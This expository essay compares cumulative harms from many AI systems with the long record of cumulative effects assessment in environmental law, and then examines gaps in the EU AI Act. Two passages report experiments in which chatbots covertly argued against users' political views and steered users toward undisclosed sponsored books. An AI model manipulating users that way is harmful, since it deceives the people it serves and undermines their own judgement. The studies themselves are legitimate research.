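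*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) found a similar effect in household budgeting. In a trial with about 4,000 Americans, some participants talked with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally advised them to spend less, and the advice changed their spending plans and what they spent. This may be excellent advice for one family, but if millions cut back in the same month, shops sell less and may lay off staff. Economists call this the paradox of thrift. The trial shows that a model can give many people the same advice and that they respond to it. It did not test whether the combined response is large enough to affect an economy.

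### Slow effects on users

Some writers expect the main harm to come from long exposure. Šucha compares low-risk AI with lead, which officials once considered safe at low levels. He argues that recommendation feeds, predictive text and AI assistants may act together as contaminants of the mind, even if each would pass a risk assessment. He describes possible damage to attention, emotional control, social bonds, decision-making and a person's sense of identity. For each, he distinguishes between documented findings, possible mechanisms and his own suspicions.

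His evidence is strongest on decision-making. People who rely on satellite navigation tend to have poorer spatial memory, and people working with more automation feel less in control of the results. From this he hypothesizes that handing many small decisions to many systems weakens judgement in general. He says it would count against this hypothesis if people who delegate heavily in one area still decide just as well in others.

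The other evidence is weaker. Studies link heavy use of several media at once to distraction, but the effects are small. Attempts to replicate the well-known finding that merely having a smartphone nearby reduces mental capacity have had mixed results. Šucha cites a warning that large studies of teenagers find only small associations between digital technology and emotional health, which are unlikely to matter clinically by themselves. Much of this research concerns phones, navigation and social media, and he acknowledges that applying it to AI needs further testing.

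The comparison with lead has its own problems. Doctors can measure lead in a child's blood, but there is no agreed measure of a person's exposure to AI. People also choose to use AI and can respond to it critically, as Šucha concedes. And lead was chosen with hindsight, since many substances that people encounter in trace amounts have done no detectable harm. Šucha proposes starting with three years of monitoring in groups that use AI to different extents, and accepts that finding no link would weaken the case for intensive regulation.

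Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make the narrower argument that developers usually test whether a given answer is acceptable, which can miss harm that builds up over many answers. Suppose someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who samples single replies would find nothing wrong. But over several weeks the assistant keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the user likes, until the user finds other explanations harder to consider.

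Li and colleagues conclude that a good score on single answers is not evidence that months of use are safe, and they call the failure to examine longer use "trajectory neglect". This blind spot is hard to correct because a gradual change leaves no single bad answer to inspect. It is also hard to show that a chatbot caused the change, since a lonely person may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Li and colleagues say that their example is only an illustration and that repeated use isn't harmful in itself.

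The few longer trials they cite give mixed results. One found that three weeks with a flattering AI changed how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. Another randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found that the assignments had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have differed from the others to begin with. A study of AI companions reported that loneliness fell briefly after use. These trials are a reason to keep measuring, but so far they give little basis for a general claim that small amounts of AI use gradually harm people.

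### The covert persuasion experiment

Researchers have tested political persuasion more directly than any other form of repeated influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

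Hidden persuasion still had a weak effect after eight weeks of repetition, moving opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The large effect of the open conversation fits other research. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with world championship debaters, professional canvassers and others in four experiments with 6,923 people. AI was reliably more persuasive, apparently because it could supply more information faster. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. A chatbot that raises a subject only in passing can't use this advantage in speed and volume.

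Ordinary information seems to persuade even less. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue a side changed people's political answers, while models that simply informed them had no measurable effect. The result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the study had defined in advance as meaningful. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success at persuasion in experiments has not appeared in real politics, although any campaign could use AI. This is some evidence against a large effect, but a campaign that uses AI to persuade people secretly has good reason not to publish its results.

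The experiment by Velez and colleagues is strong evidence against the specific claim that a chatbot can quietly and greatly change its users' political opinions over a couple of months. It also supports their view that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracy, because those experiments assign people to persuasive conversations they might never choose to have.

The experiment leaves other claims open. The chatbot argued only when its subject came up, so the small total effect could come from few exposures, weak ones or both. It also argued against whatever each person already believed. If those arguments push people in opposite directions, the effects partly cancel across a population. A company that pushed everyone the same way could shift the overall result by about the average effect, and a single point sometimes decides a close vote. The experiment tested one chatbot and one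 policy for eight weeks, and its result concerns political opinion, so it provides little evidence about judgement, attention or loneliness.

Hidden influence may also work better when people have no firm view. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose a book through a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling participants. When the assistant tried to persuade people, they chose sponsored books nearly three times as often. Most people care less about which book they get than about economic policy, and here the assistant influenced them as they were choosing. The effects could add up over many small purchases in a way that they did not for political opinions, although the experiments measured only a single choice.

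Accumulation also depends on how long each effect lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of one persuasive conversation remained after a month. If 40% carried over from each month to the next, and every new conversation were equally persuasive, the combined effect of monthly conversations would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of one. Even that limited accumulation would require people to keep coming back for arguments.

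### Could lesser harms compound into catastrophe?

The largest claim is Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that smaller disruptions from AI could add up to an irreversible collapse. Her argument has five steps, and some have stronger evidence than others.

1. Many AI systems each cause limited harm in some part of society. Her examples are manipulation, security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Cases of each already exist, so this step is the easiest to accept.
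2. Disruptions spread between economic, political and military systems. She points to trading errors that set off chains of automated responses and to a power station whose failure spreads through a grid. Both show spread within one network, whereas her argument needs it between very different ones.
3. The disruptions strengthen one another. The study of German petrol stations measured such an interaction among similar programs in one market. Her paper offers no comparable measurement for, say, surveillance and unemployment.
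4. Society gradually loses its ability to recover. The argument depends heavily on this step, and she supports it by reasoning alone. Small failures can also lead people to repair weaknesses, as fire regulations often follow fires.
5. A further shock then causes a collapse that nobody can reverse. This follows if society is fragile enough by then.

To show how the steps might fit together, she describes a world in 2040 where AI has polluted public debate, eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and made surveillance routine. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash, distrustful governments fail to cooperate and regional conflicts grow into wars. The story is coherent, but an attack that large would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed.

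One objection Kasirzadeh answers is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future, so this time should be no different. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows how quickly disruption can spread, but economies and supply chains recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse could be permanent.

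The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. This is a reasonable research plan, but until somebody carries it out, almost any run of bad news can seem to fit the hypothesis. She also writes that there is no inherent reason to think the hypothesis less plausible than a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, but she doesn't give a probability for either.

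Her hypothesis also fits small deployments poorly, because the 2040 story includes engineered pathogens and mass surveillance, which few regulators would treat as minor. The story is a reason to watch how serious risks interact, but a much weaker reason to think that appointment chatbots and property-letting tools could bring down a civilisation.

### Ranking the claims

The table lists claims from best supported to least supported. A claim ranks higher if researchers measured the combined effect itself, used real deployments or random assignment, and got similar results in more than one setting. A high rank doesn't mean the harm is large.

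| Claim | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different language models make the same errors more often than chance | Hundreds of models on two large sets of questions | How much comes from misleading questions and how much from the models |
| Shared screening software rejects some people everywhere they apply | Millions of real applications through one company | Whether those people were suitable, and whether language models do the same |
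| AI help makes a group's work more alike | Controlled writing experiments | Whether variety keeps shrinking over years |
| AI advice moves many people in the same direction | Randomised trials with experts and households | The combined effect on a profession or an economy |
| Long use of many low-risk systems weakens judgement, attention or relationships | A few trials lasting weeks, with mixed results | Long studies that follow people across several systems |
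| Lesser AI harms compound into irreversible collapse | A conceptual argument and an invented scenario | Any measurement of the later steps |

The claim that hidden political persuasion builds up to a large effect has no row, because the best direct test went against it.

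## Why reviewing one project at a time kept missing the total

In most of the AI cases above, no organisation had a duty to measure the combined effect. In many countries, however, developers of mines, roads and wind farms must estimate cumulative effects in the environmental impact assessments they submit for approval. Most have done it badly, and the reasons matter for any regime that leaves individual applicants to estimate the total.

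### What reviewers found in the assessments

A legal duty to consider cumulative effects is common. Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, searched the national laws of 195 countries. They confirmed that 186 had a law on environmental impact assessment, and that 113 of these laws (61%) mentioned cumulative effects. The true figure is probably higher, since they left out provincial laws and laws for single industries. They only counted laws, but they think poor implementation probably keeps these laws from achieving much.

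The United Kingdom has required developers to consider cumulative effects since 1988, though in ambiguous terms. Cooper and Sheate (2002), in *Cumulative effects assessment*, read 50 British environmental impact statements from 1989 to 2000. Only 24 used the term, and only nine discussed the subject, mostly without numbers. *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements* (1997) reviewed 33 American statements and found that practice had improved since 1990 but still had gaps and inconsistencies.

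More recent assessments often include a passage on cumulative effects, but it may contain little. Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States*, studied decisions that the Bureau of Land Management made in Alaska and Colorado before 2020. Officials frequently considered cumulative effects but rarely stated their methods, the scope of the analysis or their sources.

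The most detailed review concerns whales, dolphins, porpoises and seals in British waters. *Same Space, Different Standards* (Hague and colleagues, 2022) scored 93 assessments from 11 industries on 13 criteria, giving each between 13 and 52 points. The average was 24.9. Seventy of the assessments were weak or very weak, and only four were very strong, all for large offshore wind farms. Forty did not state what area they covered, and 59 did not state what period. In 66, the assessors relied on professional judgement alone to decide whether an effect was significant. None formally assessed how different pressures on the animals might interact.

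Scores rose between 2009 and 2019, mostly because of five industries that included undersea cables and offshore wind. Fish farms scored lowest. Their assessments averaged about a sixth of a page on cumulative effects, compared with 24 pages for large wind farms. The regulations state the duty in nearly the same words for most of these industries, so the wording can't explain the gap. Hague and colleagues suggest that newer industries may have been under more pressure to improve, and note that those industries had worked together on guidance.

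They also point out that regulators usually ask for less detail from small projects, so a fish farmer who wrote three sentences may have done everything the regulator asked. This is reasonable for one farm, but it means many farms can win approval without anyone estimating their combined effect.

*Obligations and aspirations* found that even the assessments for the largest offshore wind farms in British waters did not give officials what they need to know to manage cumulative effects.

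All these reviews rate the quality of the written assessments, which doesn't show whether an assessment changed a project or whether the project did harm. *Cumulative Effects as a Decision‑Forcing Analysis* (2026) notes that few studies test whether projects would have turned out differently without the analysis.

### Six faults in Canadian practice

From 1995, Canadian law required every federal environmental assessment, however brief, to consider cumulative effects. According to Noble, about 99% of these assessments were screenings, the most basic level. Canada therefore tried what many critics of thresholds ask for, requiring even small projects to account for the total effect.

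Duinker and Greig (2006), in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, concluded that such assessments were doing "more damage than good". Because the law required them, people could believe that somebody was looking after the river or the moose when nobody was. Duinker, an academic, and Greig, a consultant, had each worked on these assessments for about two decades. They based the six faults they describe on that experience, not on a formal review, and they give few examples of bad practice. Counts by other reviewers support them on several points.

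An assessor working for a developer starts in the wrong place, by asking what the project might do to a valued component, such as a moose population. Whether the component survives depends on the combined effects of all human activities. Logging changes moose habitat, for example, and hunters kill moose, so an assessor who studies a logging plan without considering hunting can't tell whether the population will last. The assessor may also lack the necessary information. The company behind the Cheviot coal mine in Alberta had to assess the mine's cumulative effects, but it had no right to see other firms' plans. Noble explains that it depended on their goodwill.

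Developers want permission to build, at the lowest cost. Duinker and Greig say that many developers care about the environment and use assessments to design better projects. But when money is tight, developers generally do only what they must. They can also reasonably ask why they should study other companies' future projects when those companies will have to write their own assessments.

One reason is ignorance of ecological thresholds, the tipping points of ecosystems, such as the one the north Atlantic cod fishery passed. Thresholds are hard to find, and the research takes longer and covers more ground than one developer can manage. Assessors may therefore have to assume that there is no threshold, or that damage grows in proportion to pressure. Some ask local people what level would be acceptable, which can work for social and cultural matters but won't reveal how much water a fish population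 needs.

Assessors usually study a project alone and then add a short chapter on cumulative effects. Many argue that a project with no significant effect of its own can't have a significant cumulative effect. Duinker and Greig counter with the example of a stream whose fish are unharmed as long as no more than 70% of the water is taken. One project takes 40% and another takes 35%. Neither would have a detectable effect alone, but together they take 75% and the fish die. An assessor who judges each project alone would approve both.

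**Confusion about the concept.** Duinker and Greig think most practitioners still do not understand cumulative effects, because few can build a quantitative model of how a project and other pressures affect a valued component. Of the 93 marine assessments, 24 did not define cumulative effects and another eight defined them only vaguely. In *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*, Blakley and Russell (2019) reviewed 171 academic papers from 2008 to 2018 and concluded that the concept was still not well understood. Duinker and Greig doubt that lists of types of cumulative effects help much, including one of their own. Such lists can suggest that cumulative effects are a special kind of effect, when the point is to assess all the pressures on the valued component.

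Assessors tend to look only a few years ahead, consider few kinds of activity and try to predict the single most likely future. Duinker and Greig recommend comparing several possible futures, because nobody can say with confidence which is most likely. Three of the marine assessments looked five to seven years ahead, which is a short time for a whale population.

Training and better guidance could reduce the confusion and bring cumulative effects into the main analysis, but a developer would still be just as eager for approval and would still lack access to its competitors' plans.

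### Who pays and who refuses

Haefele, writing about small projects, identified three more obstacles: nobody will pay for the analysis, one project can do little to reduce the total, and no official wants to refuse the project that pushes the total over the limit.

Imagine a lake that can absorb the waste water of 100 holiday cabins. A study of the whole lake might cost more than a cabin, so no single owner will pay for it. Even if somebody did, and found that the lake was close to its limit, the hundredth owner could remove only about 1% of the pollution by installing a perfect treatment system. Reducing it further would mean changing the 99 cabins that already have permission.

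Then another owner applies. Her cabin is no different from the others, and a refusal would look arbitrary to her and perhaps to a judge. The cabin adds only another 1%, so the official approves it, and has the same reasons to approve the next one. Better science would not help, because the official may already know exactly how much the lake can take.

### Dilution, shifting baselines and splitting

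Even where a law requires cumulative analysis, three technical choices can make a large total look small. They are not always deliberate.

An assessor can make a project's effect seem negligible by choosing a wide enough study area. Suppose a project clears 20 hectares of a 400-hectare wood, in a county with 40,000 hectares of woodland. It removes 5% of the wood but only 0.05% of the county's woodland. In twelve of the marine assessments studied by Hague and colleagues, assessors set the boundary at a fixed distance from the project, and that distance ranged from 0.5 to 100 kilometres. A circle with a 100-kilometre radius has 40,000 times the area of one with a 0.5-kilometre radius.

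A wide area can be suitable, but it dilutes a project's impact if the assessment leaves out the other projects inside the area. If 200 projects in the county each clear 20 hectares, together they remove 4,000 hectares, or 10% of its woodland. A very narrow area may exclude every other project. A better boundary matches the extent of the valued component, such as the range of a seal population. Thirteen of the marine assessments used this kind of boundary.

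The total can also disappear if the baseline moves after each approval. Suppose that officials treat any rise of less than 5% in a river's salt level as insignificant, and that each new project raises the level by 0.5%. If every assessor compares the river with its condition just before the project, every project passes easily. After 40 approvals the salt level is

1.005⁴⁰ ≈ 1.22

times the original, a rise of 22%. If the assessors had kept the original baseline, the tenth approval would have taken the rise past 5%.

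Today's conditions are the right starting point for working out how much salt one project adds. Duinker and Greig define a project's impact as the difference between a future with the project and a future without it, and both futures start from the present. But this difference does not show whether the river can tolerate the added salt. To judge that, the assessor must compare the total with a fixed reference or limit. Choosing the reference is partly a value judgement, as Nelson and Shirley note, because comparing a landscape with its state before colonial settlement leads to a very different conclusion about the damage so far than comparing it with its state last year.

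A developer can also avoid review by splitting a project. If the law requires an assessment for peat extraction on 50 hectares or more, a company that wants 240 hectares can apply separately for five sites of 48. The American regulations of 1978 forbade this, and an official who notices that one company owns all five sites can treat them as one project. But rules against splitting don't apply when five independent neighbours each dig 48 hectares, even though the same area of bog is lost.

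### Commission v Ireland

The European Union's highest court faced this problem when the European Commission sued Ireland in case C-392/96, Commission v Ireland. A 1985 European directive required environmental assessments for certain projects and let member states set thresholds for many others. Ireland required an assessment of peat extraction only for sites of at least 50 hectares, and it set similar size limits for planting forests and for turning wild land over to intensive farming.

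In 1999 the court ruled against Ireland. Ireland's thresholds considered only a project's size, not its nature or location, although a small project can do serious harm in a sensitive place. Ireland had also failed to take account of cumulative effects. The court said that a state must not let developers evade the law by splitting projects, or let a group of projects escape assessment when they are likely to have significant effects together. Ireland did not dispute that it had never assessed a peat extraction project, even though machines had greatly intensified small-scale digging and valuable bogs were disappearing.

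The court let states use thresholds to decide which projects needed a closer look, but not to exempt a whole class of projects whose combined effects might be serious. The ruling makes this principle binding, but leaves open who should add up the effects of many small sites and who should pay.

Some countries include a similar principle in their screening rules. Nelson and Shirley explain that officials there must consider cumulative effects when deciding whether a project needs an assessment, so a project below the usual size threshold may need one because of what surrounds it. On a strict view, even a minor addition to a badly degraded place is significant. Considering cumulative effects closes a gap left by the size threshold, but it also sends more small projects into assessments that have the weaknesses reviewers have found.

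### Separating threshold failures from weak assessments

Both failures occurred on the Saskatchewan prairie that Noble describes. Many gas wells never reached the threshold for a full assessment, and the studies for the five proposals that did reach it didn't discuss cumulative effects. A better handbook could have improved only those five studies, and lowering the threshold alone would have sent many more wells into the same kind of assessment.

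| Failure | Where it occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody examines projects below the line | Threshold | Small peat sites in Ireland |
| A developer splits a project to stay below the line | Threshold | Five sites of 48 hectares |
| Assessors drop effects that look minor alone | Assessment | The stream that loses 40% and then 35% of its water |
| A wide study area or a reset baseline hides the total | Assessment | Forty small rises in a river's salt level |
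| Assessors can't see other developers' plans | Assessment | The Cheviot mine |
| Officials know the limit but approve one more project | Final decision | The extra cabin on the lake |

Thresholds can let large projects through too. In 2007 the Saskatchewan government allowed its highways ministry to widen about 110 kilometres of road without an environmental assessment, provided builders followed standard guidelines for protecting wetlands. Officials reasoned that these precautions made significant harm unlikely. Noble cites later research that found more than 120 wetlands wholly or partly inside the construction strip, and 458 within 500 metres of the road.

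Governments can also raise the threshold for review. In 2009 Canada exempted various buildings, roads, transit systems and water supplies from federal assessment for at least two years. Each typically involved less than $10 million of federal money. Noble reports an estimate that up to 2,000 projects might qualify. He does not show that together they caused serious harm, and that would be hard to find out without assessments.

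Assessors can repeat the same reasoning within an assessment. In the 93 marine assessments, they considered a possible source of disturbance 426 times and excluded it from further analysis half the time. One reason was that the source seemed insignificant in isolation. An assessor who excludes a source for this reason applies a second threshold to each effect after the project has already passed the legal one, and so again leaves small effects out of the total.

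### The withdrawal of the American rule

The Council on Environmental Quality wrote its 1978 definition to prevent this kind of omission. In 2020, the council dropped cumulative analysis from impact statements to simplify and speed up reviews. Woolverton (2025), a critic of the change, says it went against more than forty years of court decisions that had treated cumulative analysis as a clear requirement of the act itself.

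In 2022 the Council restored the definition of cumulative impacts and removed other wording that could have narrowed reviews, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. These changes lasted less than three years. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the Council to propose withdrawing its regulations. The withdrawal took effect on 11 April 2025, according to the National Law Review's *CEQ Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations Leading to a New Look for NEPA* (2026), and a final rule confirmed it in January 2026.

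The Supreme Court narrowed the duty differently in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A federal board had approved the railway after a long environmental review. A lower court found the review inadequate, partly because the board had not fully examined the extra drilling the railway might encourage or the refining of the oil it would carry.

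On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court overturned that decision. It held that judges checking an environmental review must give the agency "substantial judicial deference". According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's summary, it also held that an agency need not study the effects of projects at another time or place that supply the one under review or depend on it.

The drilling and refining in this case were effects that the railway might help to cause, whereas cumulative review usually concerns independent projects that harm the same river or species. But those projects are also usually separate in time or place from the one under review, so an agency that wants to leave them out can now cite the ruling. The court did not forbid agencies to study such effects, but opponents will find it harder to make an unwilling agency do so.

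The Council cited the decision when it finished withdrawing its regulations. It argued that Congress, the president and the Supreme Court had all called for reform, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Agencies are now writing their own procedures and can largely choose whether to analyse cumulative effects.

These changes show how vulnerable a duty to consider cumulative effects is when it rests on regulations that a later government can withdraw. They do not show that cumulative effects are unimportant. The Council argued from its legal authority and the burden of the reviews, neither of which depends on how quickly marshes or prairies are disappearing.

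### The case against requiring the analysis

Critics of cumulative analysis have good arguments, and some of them also appear in the work of people who want it done better.

Much of the analysis is speculative because an assessor has to predict what other companies will build, perhaps decades ahead, when those companies may not have decided or may be keeping their plans secret. A forecast based on several such guesses can look scientific without being reliable. It also seems unfair to hold one company responsible for another's choices. The owners of the Cheviot mine complained that many of the pressures on the region had nothing to do with them, and Noble, who wants much stronger assessment, calls the complaint valid.

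Delay does harm as well. Chapman, writing about wave and tidal power from the perspective of consultants who prepare these studies, says in *Better consideration of cumulative effects* that uncertainty about cumulative impacts can significantly delay consent. If a clean power project waits another year, fossil fuels may supply the electricity in the meantime and add to climate change, which is itself a cumulative effect. The delay from a careful review of the risk to seals can therefore increase the total harm to the environment.

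A duty with no clear boundary also invites lawsuits. An opponent can nearly always find an omission, because the assessor could always have included another past or future project. An agency that fears lawsuits may produce a longer document without making a better decision. Rutherford and colleagues looked at legal challenges to the Bureau of Land Management that ended between 2010 and 2020, and found that those about cumulative effects focused on missing analysis. That would make it safest for an official to write something on the subject, whether or not it is useful. It would also help to explain why the bureau's documents so often mentioned cumulative effects and so rarely explained how anyone had assessed them.

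Finally, reviewers can put their effort into minor projects. When 99% of assessments are screenings of routine work and each must address cumulative effects, officials will receive thousands of short statements that a culvert or an access road adds little to the total. Each statement may be true, but they take time away from the few projects that matter most and from studying the region as a whole.

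These are strong arguments against asking every applicant to work out the total, but much weaker arguments against anyone doing it. Predicting future projects is speculative, but counting wells already drilled is not. Fairness to the applicant is a reason to give the work to someone else. A single study shared by many projects could also cause less delay than a separate study for each, provided it is ready before developers apply.

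### Moving the task from projects to regions

Duinker and Greig reach the same conclusion. Ideally, they would scrap cumulative analysis for single projects and have governments assess whole regions. Each region would follow a natural boundary, such as the land that drains into one river. Officials would compare several possible patterns of development and estimate how each would affect the valued components. They would also have to state their assumptions about ecological thresholds.

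Under this plan, small projects would no longer have to do most of the cumulative analysis. Large ones would still need an assessment, so that officials could compare their effects with the regional results. Developers would have to share relevant plans, and those who used the regional study to get approval would pay part of its cost. The plan addresses two of Haefele's obstacles, because many users would pay for a study that none could afford alone, and a government can reduce pressures from existing sources as well as from the latest applicant. It would help less with the official who must refuse the next cabin, although a published regional limit would give him a better reason than his own judgement.

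There is some evidence that the wider scale produces better analysis. Rutherford and colleagues compared the Bureau of Land Management's decisions about particular sites with the broader studies behind them. The broader studies more often gave their methods, scope and sources. This may be partly because they had larger budgets, but sharing budgets is one reason to work at that scale. Canadian regulators have since tried the approach for offshore wind. Dalhousie University describes regional assessments in Nova Scotia and in Newfoundland and Labrador, in which officials studied possible development before companies proposed individual wind farms.

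Duinker and Greig did not expect the change to be quick. When they wrote, Canadian law still required cumulative analysis in project assessments, and few regions had a development plan to assess. They also admitted having no specific ideas about how governments should do this work. More than a decade later, Blakley and Russell found that researchers were still calling for regional assessment and for strategic assessment, which examines plans and programmes before individual projects.

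A regional study can also go unused. Planners developed a framework for managing cumulative effects on the Oak Ridges Moraine, an ecologically sensitive ridge in southern Ontario, but nobody put it into practice. Noble says that regional studies are often one-off exercises with limited influence on which projects go ahead, and that the people who carry them out rarely have authority to act on the recommendations. Officials may then know the total effect and still approve the next project without considering it.

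## Testing AI laws for the same gaps

Most AI laws are too new to have a record like that of environmental assessment. But their wording already shows which harms someone must examine and which can build up without anyone being required to examine them.

### Three kinds of gap

Nelson (2025), in *Regulatory Intervention*, classifies the ways a law can miss part of a cumulative harm. Suppose activities in four categories, A to D, together damage a river. If the law covers only A and B, it has a gap by omission. If it covers A, B and C but lawmakers deliberately left out D, it has a gap by exemption. If it covers all four but many people ignore it and nobody checks, it has a gap in enforcement.

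Nelson's examples come mostly from environmental law. One law requires assessments for poultry farms with more than 60,000 places for hens. Ten neighbouring farms with 50,000 hens each would fall below that threshold, though together they would hold half a million birds. Lawmakers often exempt existing power plants from new air pollution standards. Enforcement agencies with few staff tend to focus on operators individually most likely to break the rules, so they can overlook many small breaches that matter together.

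Nelson treats isolated decisions as a separate problem. A law can cover every source of harm and still let officials judge each one as if it were the only one, as they did in most Canadian screenings. One can test an AI law by finding the unit that triggers a duty, such as a model, a system, a company or a single decision, and asking how much harm could build up without any unit triggering it. One can also ask whether anyone with a duty has to consider harm from units other than their own.

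### The AI Act's timetable and older systems

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, with duties that start in stages. The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, and hardly any of these duties have begun. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to its introduction, they were postponed because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the bodies that will supervise the Act.

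The amendment also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A supplier could sell a credit-checking tool to one letting agency in November 2027 and to 399 more in 2028, and none of the 400 copies would have to meet the high-risk duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but systems for private users have no such deadline.

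This exemption is like the one for old power plants, except that a power company can't copy an old plant 399 times. The AI exemption may not last long in practice, since AI developers often replace their models. That depends largely on whether authorities treat a new base model as a significant change in a tool's design.

### The definition of risk and the high-risk list

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The definition does not include the number of systems that could cause the same harm. A chatbot with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in a year has the same risk under this definition whether it is the only one in Europe or one of 20,000.

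A system's tier depends mainly on its purpose. According to the European Commission, which proposed the Act and oversees parts of it, classification depends on a system's function and on the specific purpose and manner of its use. An annex lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and policing. For example, software that filters job applications or monitors students for cheating is high-risk.

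For the listed uses, the Act avoids the mistake Ireland made with its peat bogs, because size doesn't affect which tier a tool is in. A tool that sifts applications for a bakery is in the same tier as one that does so for a bank. A company can't escape that tier by dividing a large system among many small customers, as a peat company might split up a large site.

Risks can build up from the AI systems that are not on the high-risk list. The Commission expects most AI systems to have no additional duties under the Act, and some, such as chatbots, only have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. This is a gap by omission, and lawmakers chose it for the same reasons that environmental agencies use thresholds. But under European environmental law, as Nelson points out, officials who decide whether a project of a listed type needs an assessment must consider how its effects would add to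 those of other projects. The AI Act does not require anyone to do this for a system outside the high-risk tier.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) exempts a listed use from the high-risk tier if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider must show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, checks for departures from past decisions, or prepares for a later assessment. A system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them, doesn't qualify.

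Providers make this judgement themselves. They must write down their reasons, show them to a national authority on request, and register the system in a public database. The procedure resembles an American categorical exclusion, but it lacks the 1978 condition that excluded actions must also be harmless cumulatively, so a provider need only consider its own system.

Suppose that an employer uses five exempt tools from different companies to prepare job applications for a human recruiter. One translates them, another extracts dates, a third looks for missing documents, and so on. If each tool spoils 2% of suitable applications at random, the share that at least one of them spoils is

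1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

Each provider could reasonably decide that a 2% error rate in a preparatory task has no material influence. But the recruiter would be using faulty information about nearly one in ten suitable applicants.

The duty to register improves on the environmental record because officials can at least see which providers have claimed the exemption. The Commission had first proposed to abolish the duty. The European Parliament and Council kept it, calling registration crucial for supervision and public accountability, but removed from the form the summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of countries where it is on sale. Providers never had to report the number of customers or the base model. A provider who thinks its system has no listed use does not register at all.

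### Adding uses under Article 7

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the list, and it comes closer than any other rule on high-risk systems to addressing combined risk. The Commission must consider how widely people use a system or are likely to, whether it could harm many people or disproportionately harm one group, and whether those affected can realistically avoid it. It must also weigh the benefits. Since the decision covers a whole category of use, the Commission could assess all letting tools together, even if each was harmless alone.

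This power applies only to new uses that belong to one of the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as a use already on the list. The text is unclear about how to compare the risks. A strict reader would compare one letting tool with one recruitment tool and find the letting tool less risky, while a more generous reader would compare all letting tools with all recruitment tools.

The Commission reviews the list every year, so it will have regular opportunities to choose. It will also need evidence, but providers of unlisted systems have no duty to supply any. The Commission could therefore find it hardest to show widespread harm from the systems it has not yet listed.

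### Assessments, monitoring and incident reports

Providers of systems in the high-risk tier must manage the systems' risks, test them and monitor them after sale. Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, before they first use it. According to the European Commission, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Each deployer describes its own use of the system and whom that use might harm, then sends the assessment to a national authority.

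Each deployer therefore studies only its own use. It may also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one by the provider, so hundreds of deployers could submit nearly the same document. The July amendment lets deployers refer to their existing data protection assessments. It also requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, to produce a template with an automated tool to help fill it in. These changes will save small businesses a good deal of work, but they also make it easier to produce the kind of short, routine statement that Canadian assessors wrote by the thousand.

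The authority that receives these assessments could compare them and look for harms that no deployer noticed, but the Act doesn't require it to.

The monitoring rule in Article 72 goes further. A provider must collect data on how its system performs throughout its life and, "where relevant", analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. This could cover an effect like the one among German petrol stations, where margins rose only when competing stations all used pricing software. But a provider has no general right to see its competitors' data, so it would face the same difficulty as the company behind the Cheviot mine. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring, with a voluntary template. If the guidance does not explain when interaction is relevant, providers can easily decide that it isn't.

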